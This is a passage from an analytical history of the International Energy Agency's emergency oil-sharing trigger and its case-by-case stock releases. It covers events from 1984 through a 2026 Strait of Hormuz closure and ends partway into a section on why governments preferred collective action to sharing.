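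Meanwhile, the countries that can release stocks discuss how much oil would calm the market and what each could provide. These talks are open to all OECD members, which in 1984 included France and Finland, neither yet in the IEA. The Board considers the results when it makes an overall decision, which must also explain how the release affects members' obligation to hold 90 days of reserves.

The table compares this with the sharing system.

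| | Sharing system | CERM |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Loss of 7 percent by the group, or more than 7 percent by one member | "Significant" net loss of world supplies |
| Who determines that it is met | Secretariat | Chairman of the Governing Board |
| What must follow | Sharing, and in a group-wide shortage a set cut in consumption, unless a special majority objects | A prompt meeting, and some contribution from every member to the response |
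| Size of each contribution | Treaty formula | National decisions after consultation |
| Timing and method | Deadlines for starting; each government chooses how to save oil | Open |
| If governments cannot agree | Measures go ahead | No joint action |

According to the decision, which Scott reprints in the third volume of the IEA history, members left so much open because they considered it impossible to determine the timing, size, rate and duration of a release before they knew the circumstances. Their caution was sensible, since the right amount depends on the season, the available stocks and what other producers do. But the 1974 treaty had already given members a formula for their reserve drawdown obligations, whatever the size of the loss. They could have written a similar rule for smaller disruptions, though it might have released too much or too little.

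The requirement that every member contribute is also less demanding than it sounds. Countries can release stocks, take other measures or do both, and under the decision, "allowing market mechanisms to operate" counts as a way to reduce consumption. A government that lets fuel prices rise could therefore claim to have contributed.

That wording suited the United States. GAO described it as the only member with neither the authority nor the intention to reduce demand by having the government allocate oil. American officials doubted that other countries' allocation plans would save enough oil in time, because governments might hesitate to impose unpopular limits early in a crisis. Members agreed in July 1984, largely at American urging, to study how much oil such measures would save.

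CERM also offers less than the selective trigger when only one country is short of oil. An embargo on one member might not reduce world supplies, because the exporter could sell the same oil elsewhere. The selective trigger would still give that member a right to oil if its loss exceeded 7 percent. Under CERM, the effect on particular countries is only one of the factors the Board considers, and no country gains a right to oil.

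The IEA history acknowledges that CERM "in effect requires a political decision" and therefore lacks the "fail-safe" feature of the sharing system. As reassurance, it notes that every member has promised to act and that the sharing system remains available for the most serious disruptions. The promise does little to replace the fail-safe, because it still depends on the Board reaching a decision. The continued availability of the sharing system was a stronger reassurance, at least until 1995, because nothing in the 1984 decision told the Board to postpone sharing if the Secretariat made a finding.

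### The Gulf crisis: waiting for a shortage

Members tested CERM in early 1988 and adopted an operating manual for it that September. Their first real chance to use CERM came when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, the United Nations Security Council banned imports from both countries, and the market lost 4.3 mb/d.

The Governing Board met on 9 August and concluded that other supplies could make up for the loss. It saw no need for an emergency response, but the executive director started the emergency surveys. On 28 September, the Board still found no physical shortage but recognised that high oil prices would hurt most members' economies. The average price of their imports rose from $16 a barrel in July to about $34 in October. Spot prices doubled in two months, compared with seven months in the Iranian crisis.

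On 8 October, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) accused the agency of "dawdling". President George H. W. Bush had offered to sell 5 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a test. The editorial accepted that the amount was small but argued that the sale, combined with similar action by the IEA, could have shown traders that governments were willing to use their stocks.

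The editorial also objected to how the IEA was looking for a shortage. It argued that without Iraqi and Kuwaiti exports, the world could not produce enough oil to sustain economic activity at its pre-invasion level. High prices and a recession would eventually reduce consumption to match supply, and the IEA could then say that no shortage had occurred and that it had been right to wait.

Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, gave the agency's answer in a 1991 speech quoted in the IEA history. He acknowledged that the crisis had caused problems but said no actual or imminent shortage had justified emergency measures before the January ultimatum to Iraq expired. He thought prices reflected fear of losing more Gulf oil.

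The stock figures support him. At the start of 1991, OECD countries held about 3.6 billion barrels, more than they had held a year earlier. Stocks would probably have fallen if consumption had been running far ahead of supply. Waiting also kept government reserves intact in case the war spread to Saudi Arabia, which had replaced much of the lost oil.

But the Board's forecast also gives the editorial some support. On 31 August, the Board listed "somewhat lower demand induced by higher prices" among the factors that would make up for the loss. If a fall in demand caused by high prices counts toward making up a loss, even a very damaging disruption may never count as a shortage. The IEA had good evidence that oil was available, but this did not show whether an earlier release could have made it cheaper.

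### The plan of January 1991

On 11 January 1991, four days before the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, the Board adopted a plan to provide 2.5 mb/d if war broke out. About four-fifths would come from stocks, and most of the rest from demand restraint. France, Finland and Iceland joined the plan although they were not IEA members.

The Board set a contribution for each country. The United States would provide 1.125 million barrels per day, Japan 350,000, Germany 187,000 and Luxembourg 2,000. Spain and Sweden offered no stocks and promised only to reduce consumption. The IEA history contrasts these individual contributions with the group-wide pledge of March 1979.

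The Board also authorised Steeg to activate the plan after consulting governments. She did so by telephone on 17 January, 24 weeks after the invasion of Kuwait but on the first day of the air campaign against Iraq. Countries had 15 days to start carrying out the plan.

For those six days in January, members had something close to an automatic trigger. They had named the event, fixed the amounts and left the final step to a civil servant. It worked quickly, but only because governments had spent five months preparing and had just agreed unanimously on the plan. They also arranged to meet within ten days of activation so they could change the plan.

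Huggins reported that the United States offered more than 4 million tonnes of oil, roughly 30 million barrels, and that buyers took about half. Germany offered less, with a similar result. Japan instead cut the reserves that companies had to hold by four days' worth of imports. Huggins argued that the amount available mattered more than the amount delivered, because it reassured the market.

The IEA's emergency group found that the plan had a significant calming effect, but it also found that the allies' military advantage, clear within hours, had a "decisive effect on markets". The release and the air campaign began on the same day, so the market's reaction cannot show how much difference the oil made.

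The decision to act also fits awkwardly with the earlier decisions to wait. On 17 January, Steeg told the press that world markets were "comfortably supplied" and that the extra oil would cover a possible temporary shortfall. She said the aim was to prevent panic and that the IEA had no price target. In December 1991, the Board concluded that the crisis had vindicated its policy of acting only on an actual or imminent loss of physical supplies. That conclusion requires a broad reading of "imminent". The Board had judged that fear of war did not justify a release in September but that the outbreak of war did in January, although oil was plentiful both times. The risk had increased by then, but members still had to judge whether it was high enough to justify a release.

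### 1995: stocks before sharing

The 1984 decision covered disruptions of any size, but members had developed it mainly for losses too small to activate the sharing system. On 22 February 1995, the Board confirmed that the decision's provisions applied to "all disruptions, regardless of size". If a loss reached the 7 percent threshold, the Board would "normally" first consider a step-by-step response. This would give stock releases, demand restraint and other measures enough time to take full effect, while members prepared to share oil if necessary.

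In March, the IEA gave two reasons: strategic stocks had grown, and the oil market had become better at redirecting supplies. The IEA history adds that spot transactions had multiplied about twentyfold since 1974 and now made up most of the international oil trade. Sharing through company supply chains would be harder to organise when so much oil changed hands in individual deals. The Board also wanted markets to remain free of price controls during a crisis, except where the emergency measures required them.

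According to the explanation, the treaty had not changed and members would activate oil sharing "if the circumstances warrant". That is legally correct, since governments still need a special majority to stop or postpone the measures after a finding.

In practice, the 1995 decision considerably weakened the automatic start. Members had agreed in advance on how they would normally use their power to delay. They had also told the Secretariat to consider planned stock releases, which could make a finding less likely. The US government had sought the decision, and its Department of Energy described it as a commitment to consider stock releases before oil allocation. After 1995, the sharing system was no longer the normal first response, even to the kind of loss it was designed for.

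American antitrust law took fourteen years to reflect the 1984 decision. The 1975 defence protected oil companies when they helped the IEA plan or carry out oil allocation, which members had never used, but not when they helped with stock releases, which members preferred. As a result, the IEA could not ask American companies for their views on the 1991 plan while preparing it.

Congress corrected this in 1998 by extending the defence to planning, testing and carrying out coordinated releases from stocks that governments own or control, and to related emergency measures. The Justice Department then amended the agreement under which eleven American oil companies worked with the IEA. The amendment replaced the reference to an international allocation plan with coordinated stock releases, followed by the distribution of available supplies "when necessary".

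### Hurricane Katrina and the crises without a release

The second joint release came in September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast at the end of August and damaged oil rigs, pipelines and refineries. The disruption was unusual for an agency founded in response to an embargo, because it hit production and refining inside the agency's largest member. Under the sharing system, the United States might have had to show that it had lost more than 7 percent of its supplies, a calculation that CERM did not require.

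The hurricane removed less oil from the market than several disruptions that led to no release. The next table gives peak losses from a 2012 IEA pamphlet. These are gross losses, before subtracting any extra oil from other producers.

| Disruption | Peak gross loss (mb/d) | Joint release |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990–91 | 4.3 | Yes, after 24 weeks |
| Suspension of Iraqi exports, 2001 | 2.1 | No |
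| Strike in Venezuela, 2002–03 | 2.6 | No |
| War in Iraq, 2003 | 2.3 | No |
| Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, 2005 | 1.5 | Yes, the month after Katrina struck |
| Civil war in Libya, 2011 | 1.6 | Yes, after about four months |

The three disruptions without a release were all larger than the two that led to releases in 2005 and 2011. The decisions may still have been consistent, because the IEA says in the pamphlet that it also considers how long a disruption may last and how much oil other producers can add. Damage to refineries can also create a shortage of petrol even when crude oil is available. But anyone predicting releases from the size of the loss alone would have been wrong in most of these cases.

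Members sometimes prepared for a release and then decided against it. In early 2003, when the strike in Venezuela, unrest in Nigeria and the approaching war in Iraq coincided with low stocks, the agency consulted governments, companies and producers. In a 2005 fact sheet, the IEA argued that market participants knew it was ready to act and that this had reduced the risk. That is possible, but as hard to verify as the claim that the sharing system deterred embargoes. Low stocks alone did not prompt a release either. In February 2000, MarineLink reported that the Board said it was not contemplating one, even though the market was tight and the Board wanted producers to increase output quickly.

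### Libya: was the loss large enough?

Libya's civil war produced the most open dispute over the use of emergency stocks. By the time the IEA announced a release on 23 June 2011, the fighting had kept an estimated 132 million barrels off the market, according to Clayton. Oil prices had risen more than 20 percent in six months. Members offered about 60 million barrels, enough to replace the peak loss of 1.6 mb/d for just over five weeks.

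IEA members took nearly four months to agree. American officials started lobbying in March and at first met "nothing but resistance". Talks among all 28 members were under way by late April. In May, President Barack Obama spoke to the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and sent a secret delegation to the Gulf. Members decided to act only after OPEC failed to agree on higher production quotas in June.

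Twelve countries made oil available. The United States provided 30.6 million barrels, slightly more than half, followed by Japan with 7.9 million and South Korea with 3.5 million. The other 16 members released no stocks, although the 1984 decision calls for every member to contribute. Some countries sold oil from public reserves, while others reduced the amount that companies had to store and let them decide whether to sell the excess.

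Critics argued that the IEA was trying to manage prices. Some analysts called the release a form of economic stimulus, since Western governments were worried about a weak recovery and had little political room to spend more. Critics also pointed to the delay. Guy Caruso of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said most refiners he had talked to seemed to have enough oil and that the market had already rearranged many of its supplies.

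The IEA answered in its July *Oil Market Report* that it had not been aiming for a particular price. It said it had acted because OPEC producers had not increased output by much before June, and company stocks were at risk of falling to the bottom of their normal seasonal range. The release was meant to bridge the gap until more oil arrived from the Gulf. The agency also said that critics could not complain both that it had acted too late and that it had failed to lower prices.

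Clayton accepted that there was a real shortage of one kind of oil. Libya exported light, low-sulphur crude, which many refineries in southern Europe needed. Saudi Arabia had spare capacity, but its crude was heavier and contained more sulphur. Company stocks in Europe had fallen well below normal by March. Clayton reported sharply different opinions on whether the shortage was severe and widespread enough to justify joint action, and he did not settle the question.

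The group was clearly nowhere near the 7 percent trigger, because the peak loss was less than 2 percent of world oil consumption, then about 90 mb/d. But the trigger counts all barrels alike, so it would not have accounted for the difference between Libyan and Saudi crude. A case-by-case decision could take oil quality into account, but without a fixed standard, members could not easily prove that they had acted because of quality and not fuel prices.

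The price of Brent crude, a global benchmark, fell 6 percent on the day of the announcement and another 2 percent the next day. By the first week of July, it was $4 a barrel higher than on announcement day. Clayton attributed the rebound largely to better economic news.

Other evidence suggests that the oil helped. American refiners used crude from the reserve instead of West African imports, leaving those for European buyers. The premium on low-sulphur crude largely disappeared in the second half of the year. The release of refined products in Europe probably did much less. Refiners there already held more stock than the law required and were earning little or nothing on fuel, so permission to sell more gave them no reason to.

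Clayton also thought the slow decision had reduced the benefit. An announcement in March or April, when oil was climbing to $125 a barrel, might have helped calm the market and would have made it harder to dismiss Libya as a pretext. Disagreements continued after the decision. In July, officials told reporters that Germany and Italy had been reluctant and would probably resist a second release. Prices jumped the day this became public. If a release works partly by convincing traders that more oil may follow, open disagreement among governments weakens it.

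### Two releases in 2022

Members acted much faster after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 1 March, they agreed unanimously to provide 60 million barrels. The IEA put this at 2 million barrels a day for 30 days, or 4 percent of members' emergency stockpiles.

The decision took five days. Even if the Secretariat had made a finding on the day of the invasion, the treaty would have allowed up to 23 days to put the sharing measures in place. The case-by-case procedure can therefore be faster than the automatic one when governments already agree, as they did in 2022. In 2011, when governments did not agree at the outset, it took nearly four months.

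The March decision set a total before anyone knew who would supply it. Countries then spent several days considering what they could offer, the IEA reported when commitments had reached 61.7 million barrels. The final figure was almost 62.7 million, with more than two-thirds from public stocks, according to a later IEA update. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes the general rule that each country's contribution should match its share of members' oil consumption. This gives governments a starting point for negotiations, but the rule applies only after they agree on a release.

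The stated reasons for releasing stocks had also become broader. In 1990, the Board waited because it found no physical shortage. The March 2022 release was meant to relieve "increasing tightness" in the oil market. A month later, the IEA described a second release as a response to "market turmoil" caused by the invasion. Ministers from the 31 member countries agreed to it on 1 April and left the details until the following week.

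Member countries committed 120 million barrels over six months to this second release, about twice as much as to the first. The IEA confirmed that the United States supplied half, but those barrels were part of a larger release from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve that the US government had announced on 31 March, the day before the ministers met.

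## The 2026 Hormuz closure as a test of the trigger

The simplest explanation for the unused trigger in most crises since 1974, that the group lost too little oil, is hardest to defend for 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and within days tankers had almost stopped sailing through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. An average of 20 mb/d of oil had passed through the strait in 2025, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March, exports through it were below 10 percent of their prewar level, according to the IEA (2026).

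### The decision of 11 March

Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, convened the 32 member governments on 10 March. The next day, they agreed unanimously to make 400 million barrels available, more than twice the combined total of the two 2022 releases. Each country could set its own timetable. In an update with figures as of 15 March, the IEA (2026) expected members in Asia and Oceania to start releasing oil immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas to follow from the end of the month.

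The total had grown to 426 million barrels by the time the IEA (2026) published a list of national contributions.

| Country | Contribution (million barrels) | Source of the oil |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Public stocks, all crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | Public stocks of crude and industry stocks of refined products |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | Not yet specified |
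| Germany | 19.5 | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | Not yet specified |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Industry stocks, mostly refined products |
| 23 other countries | 80.0 | Mostly industry stocks |

The United States and Japan together provided almost three-fifths of the oil. Every member except Slovakia and Switzerland was listed as contributing, whereas in 2011 more than half of the members released nothing. Members planned to free about 119 million barrels by lowering the stocks that companies had to hold.

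### How much oil was missing

Estimates of the loss vary widely, depending on where in the supply chain one measures it. In *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), the IEA put flows through the strait at an average of 2.7 mb/d from March to May, a gross loss of about 17 mb/d. MEES estimated that the closure instantly removed around 15 mb/d from global markets.

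Some of this oil reached buyers by other routes. Saudi Arabia can pump crude across the country to the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has a pipeline to a port outside the strait. The April edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) found that exports by such routes, including a pipeline from Iraq to Turkey, had risen from less than 4 mb/d to 7.2 mb/d. That left exports down by just over 13 mb/d.

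Higher output in other regions, such as the United States and Brazil, reduced the loss further. World supply still fell by 10.1 mb/d in March, to 97 mb/d. It fell again in April, to 95.1 mb/d, 12.8 mb/d less than in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global oil supply fell 1.8M barrels per day in April* (2026), a news report on the IEA's May figures. The trigger calculation uses these net figures.

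Even the net figures understate what importers lost at first, because they count all the oil producers pumped, including oil they could not ship out. In March, about 120 million barrels, or 3.9 mb/d, piled up on tankers and in tanks around the Gulf. But tankers that had left before the war were still arriving, so many importers did not feel the full loss until April.

### Applying the 7 percent formula

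The Secretariat's early method assumes that members lose the same percentage of their oil as the world does. The IEA's monthly reports give figures for the OECD, which has six more members than the IEA, none of them a large consumer. OECD countries used 45.9 mb/d in 2025, or 44 percent of the world total. If that is taken as the group's normal supply, the 7 percent threshold is a loss of 3.2 mb/d.

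As in earlier crises, the hard part is estimating how much oil members would have received without the war. They might have received only what they used in 2025, or they might also have received 44 percent of the world's prewar surplus of production over consumption. The table shows the result for each assumption, with the world's loss measured from February output.

| Period | World supply (mb/d) | Loss since February (mb/d) | Group's loss if it would have received only its 2025 consumption | Group's loss if it would also have received its share of the surplus |
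|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, as forecast on 12 March | 99.1 | 8.0 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| March | 97.0 | 10.1 | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| April | 95.1 | 12.8 | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| August | 100.1 | 7.8 | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| October | 105.4 | 2.5 | 2.3% | None |

In March, the group's loss was a borderline 7.0 percent if members are credited with part of the surplus, but subtracting the oil stuck in the Gulf would raise it to almost 11 percent. In April, the loss was above 7 percent under both assumptions. By October, it was clearly below the threshold.

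The loss in April may even have reached the treaty's 12 percent threshold. Before the war, the IEA forecast world demand of about 105.3 mb/d in 2026 and a surplus of 3.7 mb/d, which implies a supply of 109 mb/d. Measured against that forecast instead of February's output, the world lost almost 13 percent of its supply in April. The group's loss would also be almost 13 percent if, without the war, it would have received only as much oil as it consumed in 2025.

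The loss was also long. World supply from March to September averaged 8 mb/d less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). After several months, nobody could reasonably have called this an interruption that would soon end. War is also one of the causes that Lantzke expressly accepted in his 1980 letter.

In the first weeks, the case for a finding was less clear. The March edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026), published the day after the release decision, forecast that supply would fall by 8 mb/d that month. The actual fall was a quarter larger, so the early forecast, as in 1979, made the situation look better than it was. On the forecast figures, the loss is only half a percentage point above the threshold, even under the assumption more favourable to activation. Adding 0.25 mb/d to the estimate of what members would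 otherwise have received would have brought the result below 7 percent.

The 1995 decision that the Secretariat should consider planned stock releases could also have changed the result. In May, the release was adding 2.5 mb/d to the market. If the Secretariat subtracted that amount from the group's loss in April, the higher estimate would fall from 11.9 to 6.4 percent and the lower one from 8.9 to 3.4 percent.

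### What members themselves lost

The proportional method could be badly wrong for this crisis, because most of the oil that normally passes through Hormuz goes to Asia. The share was about 80 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Japan and South Korea are IEA members, but China and India are not.

A loss of 3.2 mb/d is a little under a fifth of the oil that stopped flowing through the strait. Members had probably been buying at least that much of it, since they included Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. But many of them found other suppliers. China, which had spent months filling its storage tanks, also cut its crude imports by 4.6 mb/d between February and May, leaving more oil for everyone else.

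The group's actual shortfall can be roughly estimated without knowing where each cargo went. The oil members consume must come from their own production, net imports or stocks, so their shortfall is the fall in their consumption plus the oil they took from stocks. In May, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) forecast that OECD consumption in the second quarter would be 0.93 mb/d lower than a year earlier. Adding the 2.5 mb/d from the emergency release gives a shortfall of 3.4 mb/d, or 7.5 percent of normal consumption.

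The IEA's June *Oil Market Report* (2026) raised the estimated fall in world consumption from 2.45 to 5 mb/d. If the OECD's share of the fall stayed the same, the OECD's shortfall would be 4.4 mb/d, or 9.6 percent.

These figures could be off by several percentage points. The true shortfall would be smaller if companies stored some of the released oil. It would be larger if they also drew on their own stocks. The release also included some extra production. Part of the shortfall was voluntary, because American companies sold more oil abroad. US exports of crude and refined products reached a record 13.1 mb/d in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. The formula counts exports to non-members as a loss to the group, even when the seller just got a better price in Asia.

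The selective trigger is harder to assess because it depends on each country's losses. A country that normally gets half of its oil through the strait would pass the 7 percent threshold if it failed to replace about one-seventh of that oil. Japan and South Korea could easily have had a shortfall that large, but they might not have qualified if their governments filled the gap from reserves.

The estimates all have weaknesses, but together they make it hard to argue that the 2026 loss was too small to meet the trigger. The group's loss probably passed 7 percent for at least part of the spring, before counting the stock release. The best estimate for 1979 was about half that.

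### No public sign of a finding

The IEA's public statements on the crisis mention no finding by the Secretariat and no request by any member to activate the treaty's measures or share oil. The announcement of 11 March, the two updates on national contributions and Birol's later statements all describe a collective action, the IEA's term for a joint response that members agree on for one crisis. News reports on the decisions of March and October do not mention a finding or a request either.

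Governments may still have discussed activation in private, and the Secretariat may have done the calculation without publishing it. Sweden's 1979 request became public because a British minister discussed it in Parliament the next day. No comparable statement has come to light for 2026, and the public record does not explain the absence of a finding.

The IEA's current description of its emergency role also omits the treaty's system, including the 7 percent threshold and the allocation of oil. The measures it lists are stock releases, demand restraint, fuel switching, extra production and looser fuel standards. In the process it describes, the Secretariat makes an assessment that may lead to a recommendation, and the members then reach agreement.

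### Eleven days against 23

Members agreed on the release 11 days after the war began. The treaty's maximum is 23 days after a finding.

The 11 days end with a decision and the 23 end with measures in force, so the two periods are not directly comparable. If the Secretariat had made a finding on 28 February, governments' time to object would have ended by 8 March, three days before the actual decision, and the measures would have been due by 23 March.

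The Secretariat could not realistically have made a finding on the first day of the war, because it would first have had to consult oil companies and estimate the net loss. It published its forecast of an 8 mb/d loss on 12 March. A finding that day would have put the measures in force by 4 April at the latest, so the voluntary decision was probably faster.

The oil took longer to arrive. Stocks from Europe and the Americas became available only from the end of March, and the release was still building up over the following weeks. If members had made the treaty's full 7 percent cut in consumption on schedule, they would have saved 3.2 mb/d by early April, more than the release was supplying in May. But members missed a 5 percent target in 1979, which suggests that the real savings would have been smaller and later.

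### What the release did for exposed importers

A release of 400 million barrels could have replaced March's net loss of 10.1 mb/d for about 40 days. The closure lasted much longer, and by June the Middle East had lost more than 1.3 billion barrels of supply in total. In May the release supplied 2.5 mb/d, which was about a fifth of April's net loss and a little over half the amount by which China cut its crude imports.

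On 16 March, Birol called the release a "buffer for now" and said it had helped to restrain prices, according to WDEF's *IEA says emergency oil stocks could be tapped again if needed*. Prices kept rising, and North Sea Dated, a benchmark for physical crude cargoes, reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than double its level before the war. Prices might have risen further without the release, but it did not prevent a severe shock.

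Asian members could use their own stocks immediately, which helped countries with large reserves, such as Japan. For any other oil, they had to compete for cargoes with every other buyer.

Under the treaty's sharing formula, a member with no net imports must give up 7 percent of its normal consumption once the general trigger takes effect. For a country that uses 20 mb/d, roughly the American level, that is 1.4 mb/d. Members that had lost more than the group as a whole would have had a claim on that oil. In 2026 the United States provided about four months' worth of such an obligation, but the oil went to whoever bought it.

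Putting extra oil on the open market was better for countries outside the IEA than the sharing system, under which they would have had no rights. The extra oil could at least lower the price they paid. In March, the agency warned that the crisis threatened supplies of liquefied petroleum gas for cooking, especially in India and East Africa. Petrochemical plants across Asia reportedly cut production by 10 to 30 percent of capacity.

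Demand restraint was also voluntary. In *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026), the IEA offered ten options for reducing oil use and left each government to decide which to adopt. It acknowledged that even adopting all ten in every country would not replace the lost oil. In its April report, the agency warned that a long closure would soon require further deliberate cuts in demand. World consumption fell by 5 mb/d in the second quarter because of high prices and physical shortages as well as government policies.

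### Diesel and the October agreements

By summer, refined products had become a bigger problem than crude oil. The United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in June, and exports through the strait increased before fighting resumed in July. Birol's July *IEA Executive Director statement on oil markets* reported that markets for diesel and other refined products were considerably tighter than the crude market.

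The release was poorly suited to this shortage. According to the IEA's list of contributions, 301 million of the 426 million barrels were crude, including the entire US contribution. Crude is useful only if refineries can process it, and attacks and blocked exports had shut nearly 3 mb/d of refining capacity in the Gulf. Ukrainian attacks had also reduced Russia's output of refined products. European members were better prepared, since about two-thirds of their contribution was refined products.

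In *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, Schuler (2026) reported that the Middle East exported 1.9 mb/d of refined products in September, down from 4.7 mb/d before the war. Total flows through the strait had by then recovered to 10.9 mb/d, more than half the normal level. Exports of diesel and similar fuels from the Middle East and Russia were 1.3 mb/d lower than a year earlier.

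The sharing system would have had a similar weakness, since a country could have had enough oil under the system's formula and still been short of diesel.

Jet fuel was a more encouraging case, because refiners made up for the shortage faster than governments could have negotiated over it. The Middle East normally supplied up to three-quarters of Europe's net jet fuel imports, and in April the IEA calculated that some European airports could run short by June if buyers replaced only half of the lost supply. American and European refineries then raised their output to record levels, and exports from West Africa almost doubled. By late June, the IEA thought these changes had significantly eased the concern.

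Deliveries from the emergency release had meanwhile slowed. Members had released about 290 million barrels by 21 July, an average of 2.2 mb/d since the March decision. By 3 October, the total was about 325 million, according to Xinhua's *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves* (2026). Deliveries had therefore averaged less than 0.5 mb/d since 21 July, while diesel remained scarce.

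The G7 pushed to speed up the release. On 2 October, its leaders promised to release up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil over four months. In the *G7 Leaders’ statement on global energy security and market stability* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they also agreed to coordinate refinery maintenance so that too many plants would not close at once. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that President Donald Trump had earlier threatened to ban American diesel exports if the other members did not put more fuel on the market. An export ban by the largest member would have been the kind of conflict between allies that the IEA's founders wanted to prevent.

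IEA members agreed on 7 October to speed up the remaining releases and prioritize diesel. The Governing Board confirmed on 15 October that about 330 million barrels had reached the market and about 100 million remained, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel that members would release as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The Board did not set a timetable.

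Some governments and analysts doubted that the 100 million barrels in the October agreements were new. Members had committed 426 million barrels in March and delivered 330 million, leaving 96 million outstanding, so the October agreements mostly sped up deliveries that members had already promised. The case-by-case procedure had produced a unanimous decision in 11 days, but seven months later almost a quarter of the oil had still not been delivered.

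World oil supply reached 105.4 mb/d in October and exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, partly because tankers were crossing the strait with their tracking signals switched off. Brent crude still cost about $96 a barrel on 13 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). At that point, the IEA expected members to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, including 15 million barrels of diesel, which it called a "critical bridge" until refineries recovered. The diesel release would average about 0.14 mb/d over that period, roughly a tenth of the September fall in diesel exports from the Middle East and Russia.

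## Why governments preferred to decide case by case

The most obvious reason the sharing system went unused is that members never lost enough oil, but that probably no longer held in 2026. Officials, historians and critics have offered other reasons. The trigger is based on barrels lost, so it can miss a crisis that does its damage through price. Sharing takes oil from countries that are still receiving theirs. Governments built up large stocks, which they could sell without taking oil from anyone, and many came to trust spot markets more than official allocation. The system may also have been useful while inactive, as a deterrent to embargoes or as a last resort.

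These explanations lead to different expectations about the crises of 1979, 1990–91 and 2026.

| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | 1979 | 1990–91 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses were too small | Sharing starts once a loss passes 7 percent | Fits the group, not Sweden | Fits | Probably fails |
| Damage came through price | Governments respond to prices while the measured loss is small | Fits | Partly: they waited five months | Cannot tell: volume and price both moved |
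| Sharing cost donors too much | Resistance grows with the amount owed | Weak: Sweden's partners owed little | Untested | Fits, but no objection is on record |
| Stocks were cheaper | Sharing while stocks are low, releases once they are high | Fails: low stocks, no sharing | Fits | Fits |
| Governments preferred markets | They refuse even cheap sharing | Fits | Fits | Mostly fits |
| The system deterred embargoes | Exporters do not try to coerce members | Untested | Untested | Weak test |
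| It was a last resort | Sharing starts in the worst crisis | Untested | Untested | Fails, unless something worse was meant |

### Small losses and high prices

IEA members' combined loss stayed below 7 percent in 1979 and 1990–91 only because Saudi Arabia and other exporters pumped more. According to the IEA history, 4.3 million barrels a day (mb/d) left the market in August 1990, and about two-thirds of that, almost 2.9 mb/d, directly affected IEA countries. OECD stocks of about 3.6 billion barrels equalled roughly 99 days of consumption, which implies that the industrial countries used about 36 mb/d. Without extra oil from elsewhere, IEA members would therefore have lost about 8 percent of their oil.

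The two crises are therefore weak evidence of what governments would have done if losses had exceeded the threshold. Sweden's loss of oil supply in 1979 and the group's probable loss in 2026 are better tests, and neither led to sharing.

IEA members evidently objected to more than the level of the 7 percent threshold. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex*, a history of international energy organisations, write that the threshold soon proved "too restrictive" and that members therefore created the CERM procedure in 1984. This explains why members wanted something for smaller losses, but they could have lowered the threshold. They instead adopted a procedure without any number, and in 1995 they gave it priority above 7 percent as well.

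Governments looked for another tool partly because of price. The economists Horwich and Weimer pointed out in their 1984 article *The Next Oil Shock* that the cost of adjusting to an oil shock grows faster than the shock itself, so doubling the price rise more than doubles the damage. The damage done by a given loss of oil also changed over time. In *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III*, a continuation of the IEA history by a later legal counsel, Bamberger (2004) quotes a forecast from the agency's 1996 strategy. As transport took a growing share of oil, consumers would find it harder to use less at short notice, and even a small loss would need a larger price rise to balance the market. By that reasoning, a 5 percent loss could hurt more in the 1990s than in the 1970s, although it was just as far below the trigger.

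Yet governments did not consistently respond to price once they were free to do so. In 1990, they waited while prices doubled. Prices peaked again in September 2000, at nearly $40 a barrel. That autumn, the United States released 30 million barrels on its own, citing a need for heating oil in the Northeast, while the IEA's Governing Board concluded that there was enough crude oil to meet demand.

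### Who would have given up oil

As GAO warned in 1981, the United States would have owed oil in most disruptions. Keohane (1978), in *The international energy agency*, found that it was also the most influential government in the bargaining that produced the emergency system. A core group of the United States, Germany and the Secretariat dominated the agency's politics. The officials who had to make a finding therefore worked closely with the government likely to owe the most oil, and had good reason not to surprise it.

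But governments must have objected to more than the amount of oil they would have had to share. In 1979, Sweden's partners would have had to share very little, and they still did not support activation. They may have feared setting a precedent, since Italy was also short of oil. In 2026, the United States committed about as much oil to the stock release as four months of sharing would have required.

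It was willing to sell the oil from storage, at the market price and on its own timetable. Selling stocks is politically much easier than sharing, because it helps hold down fuel prices for the seller's own voters as well as for foreigners. Sharing requires a government to send oil abroad while asking those voters to use less.

Gottlieb's *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation* instead attributes the West's failure to rebuild a working oil regime to the decline of American power in oil. That is plausible for the 1970s, when the United States had become a large importer and had lost its spare capacity. It fits 2026 poorly, because American oil exports were then at a record. If American weakness had been the main obstacle, the system should have been easier to use by then. But higher production also meant that the United States would have owed more oil, so it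 had a reason to avoid activation even when it was no longer weak.

### Stocks and markets

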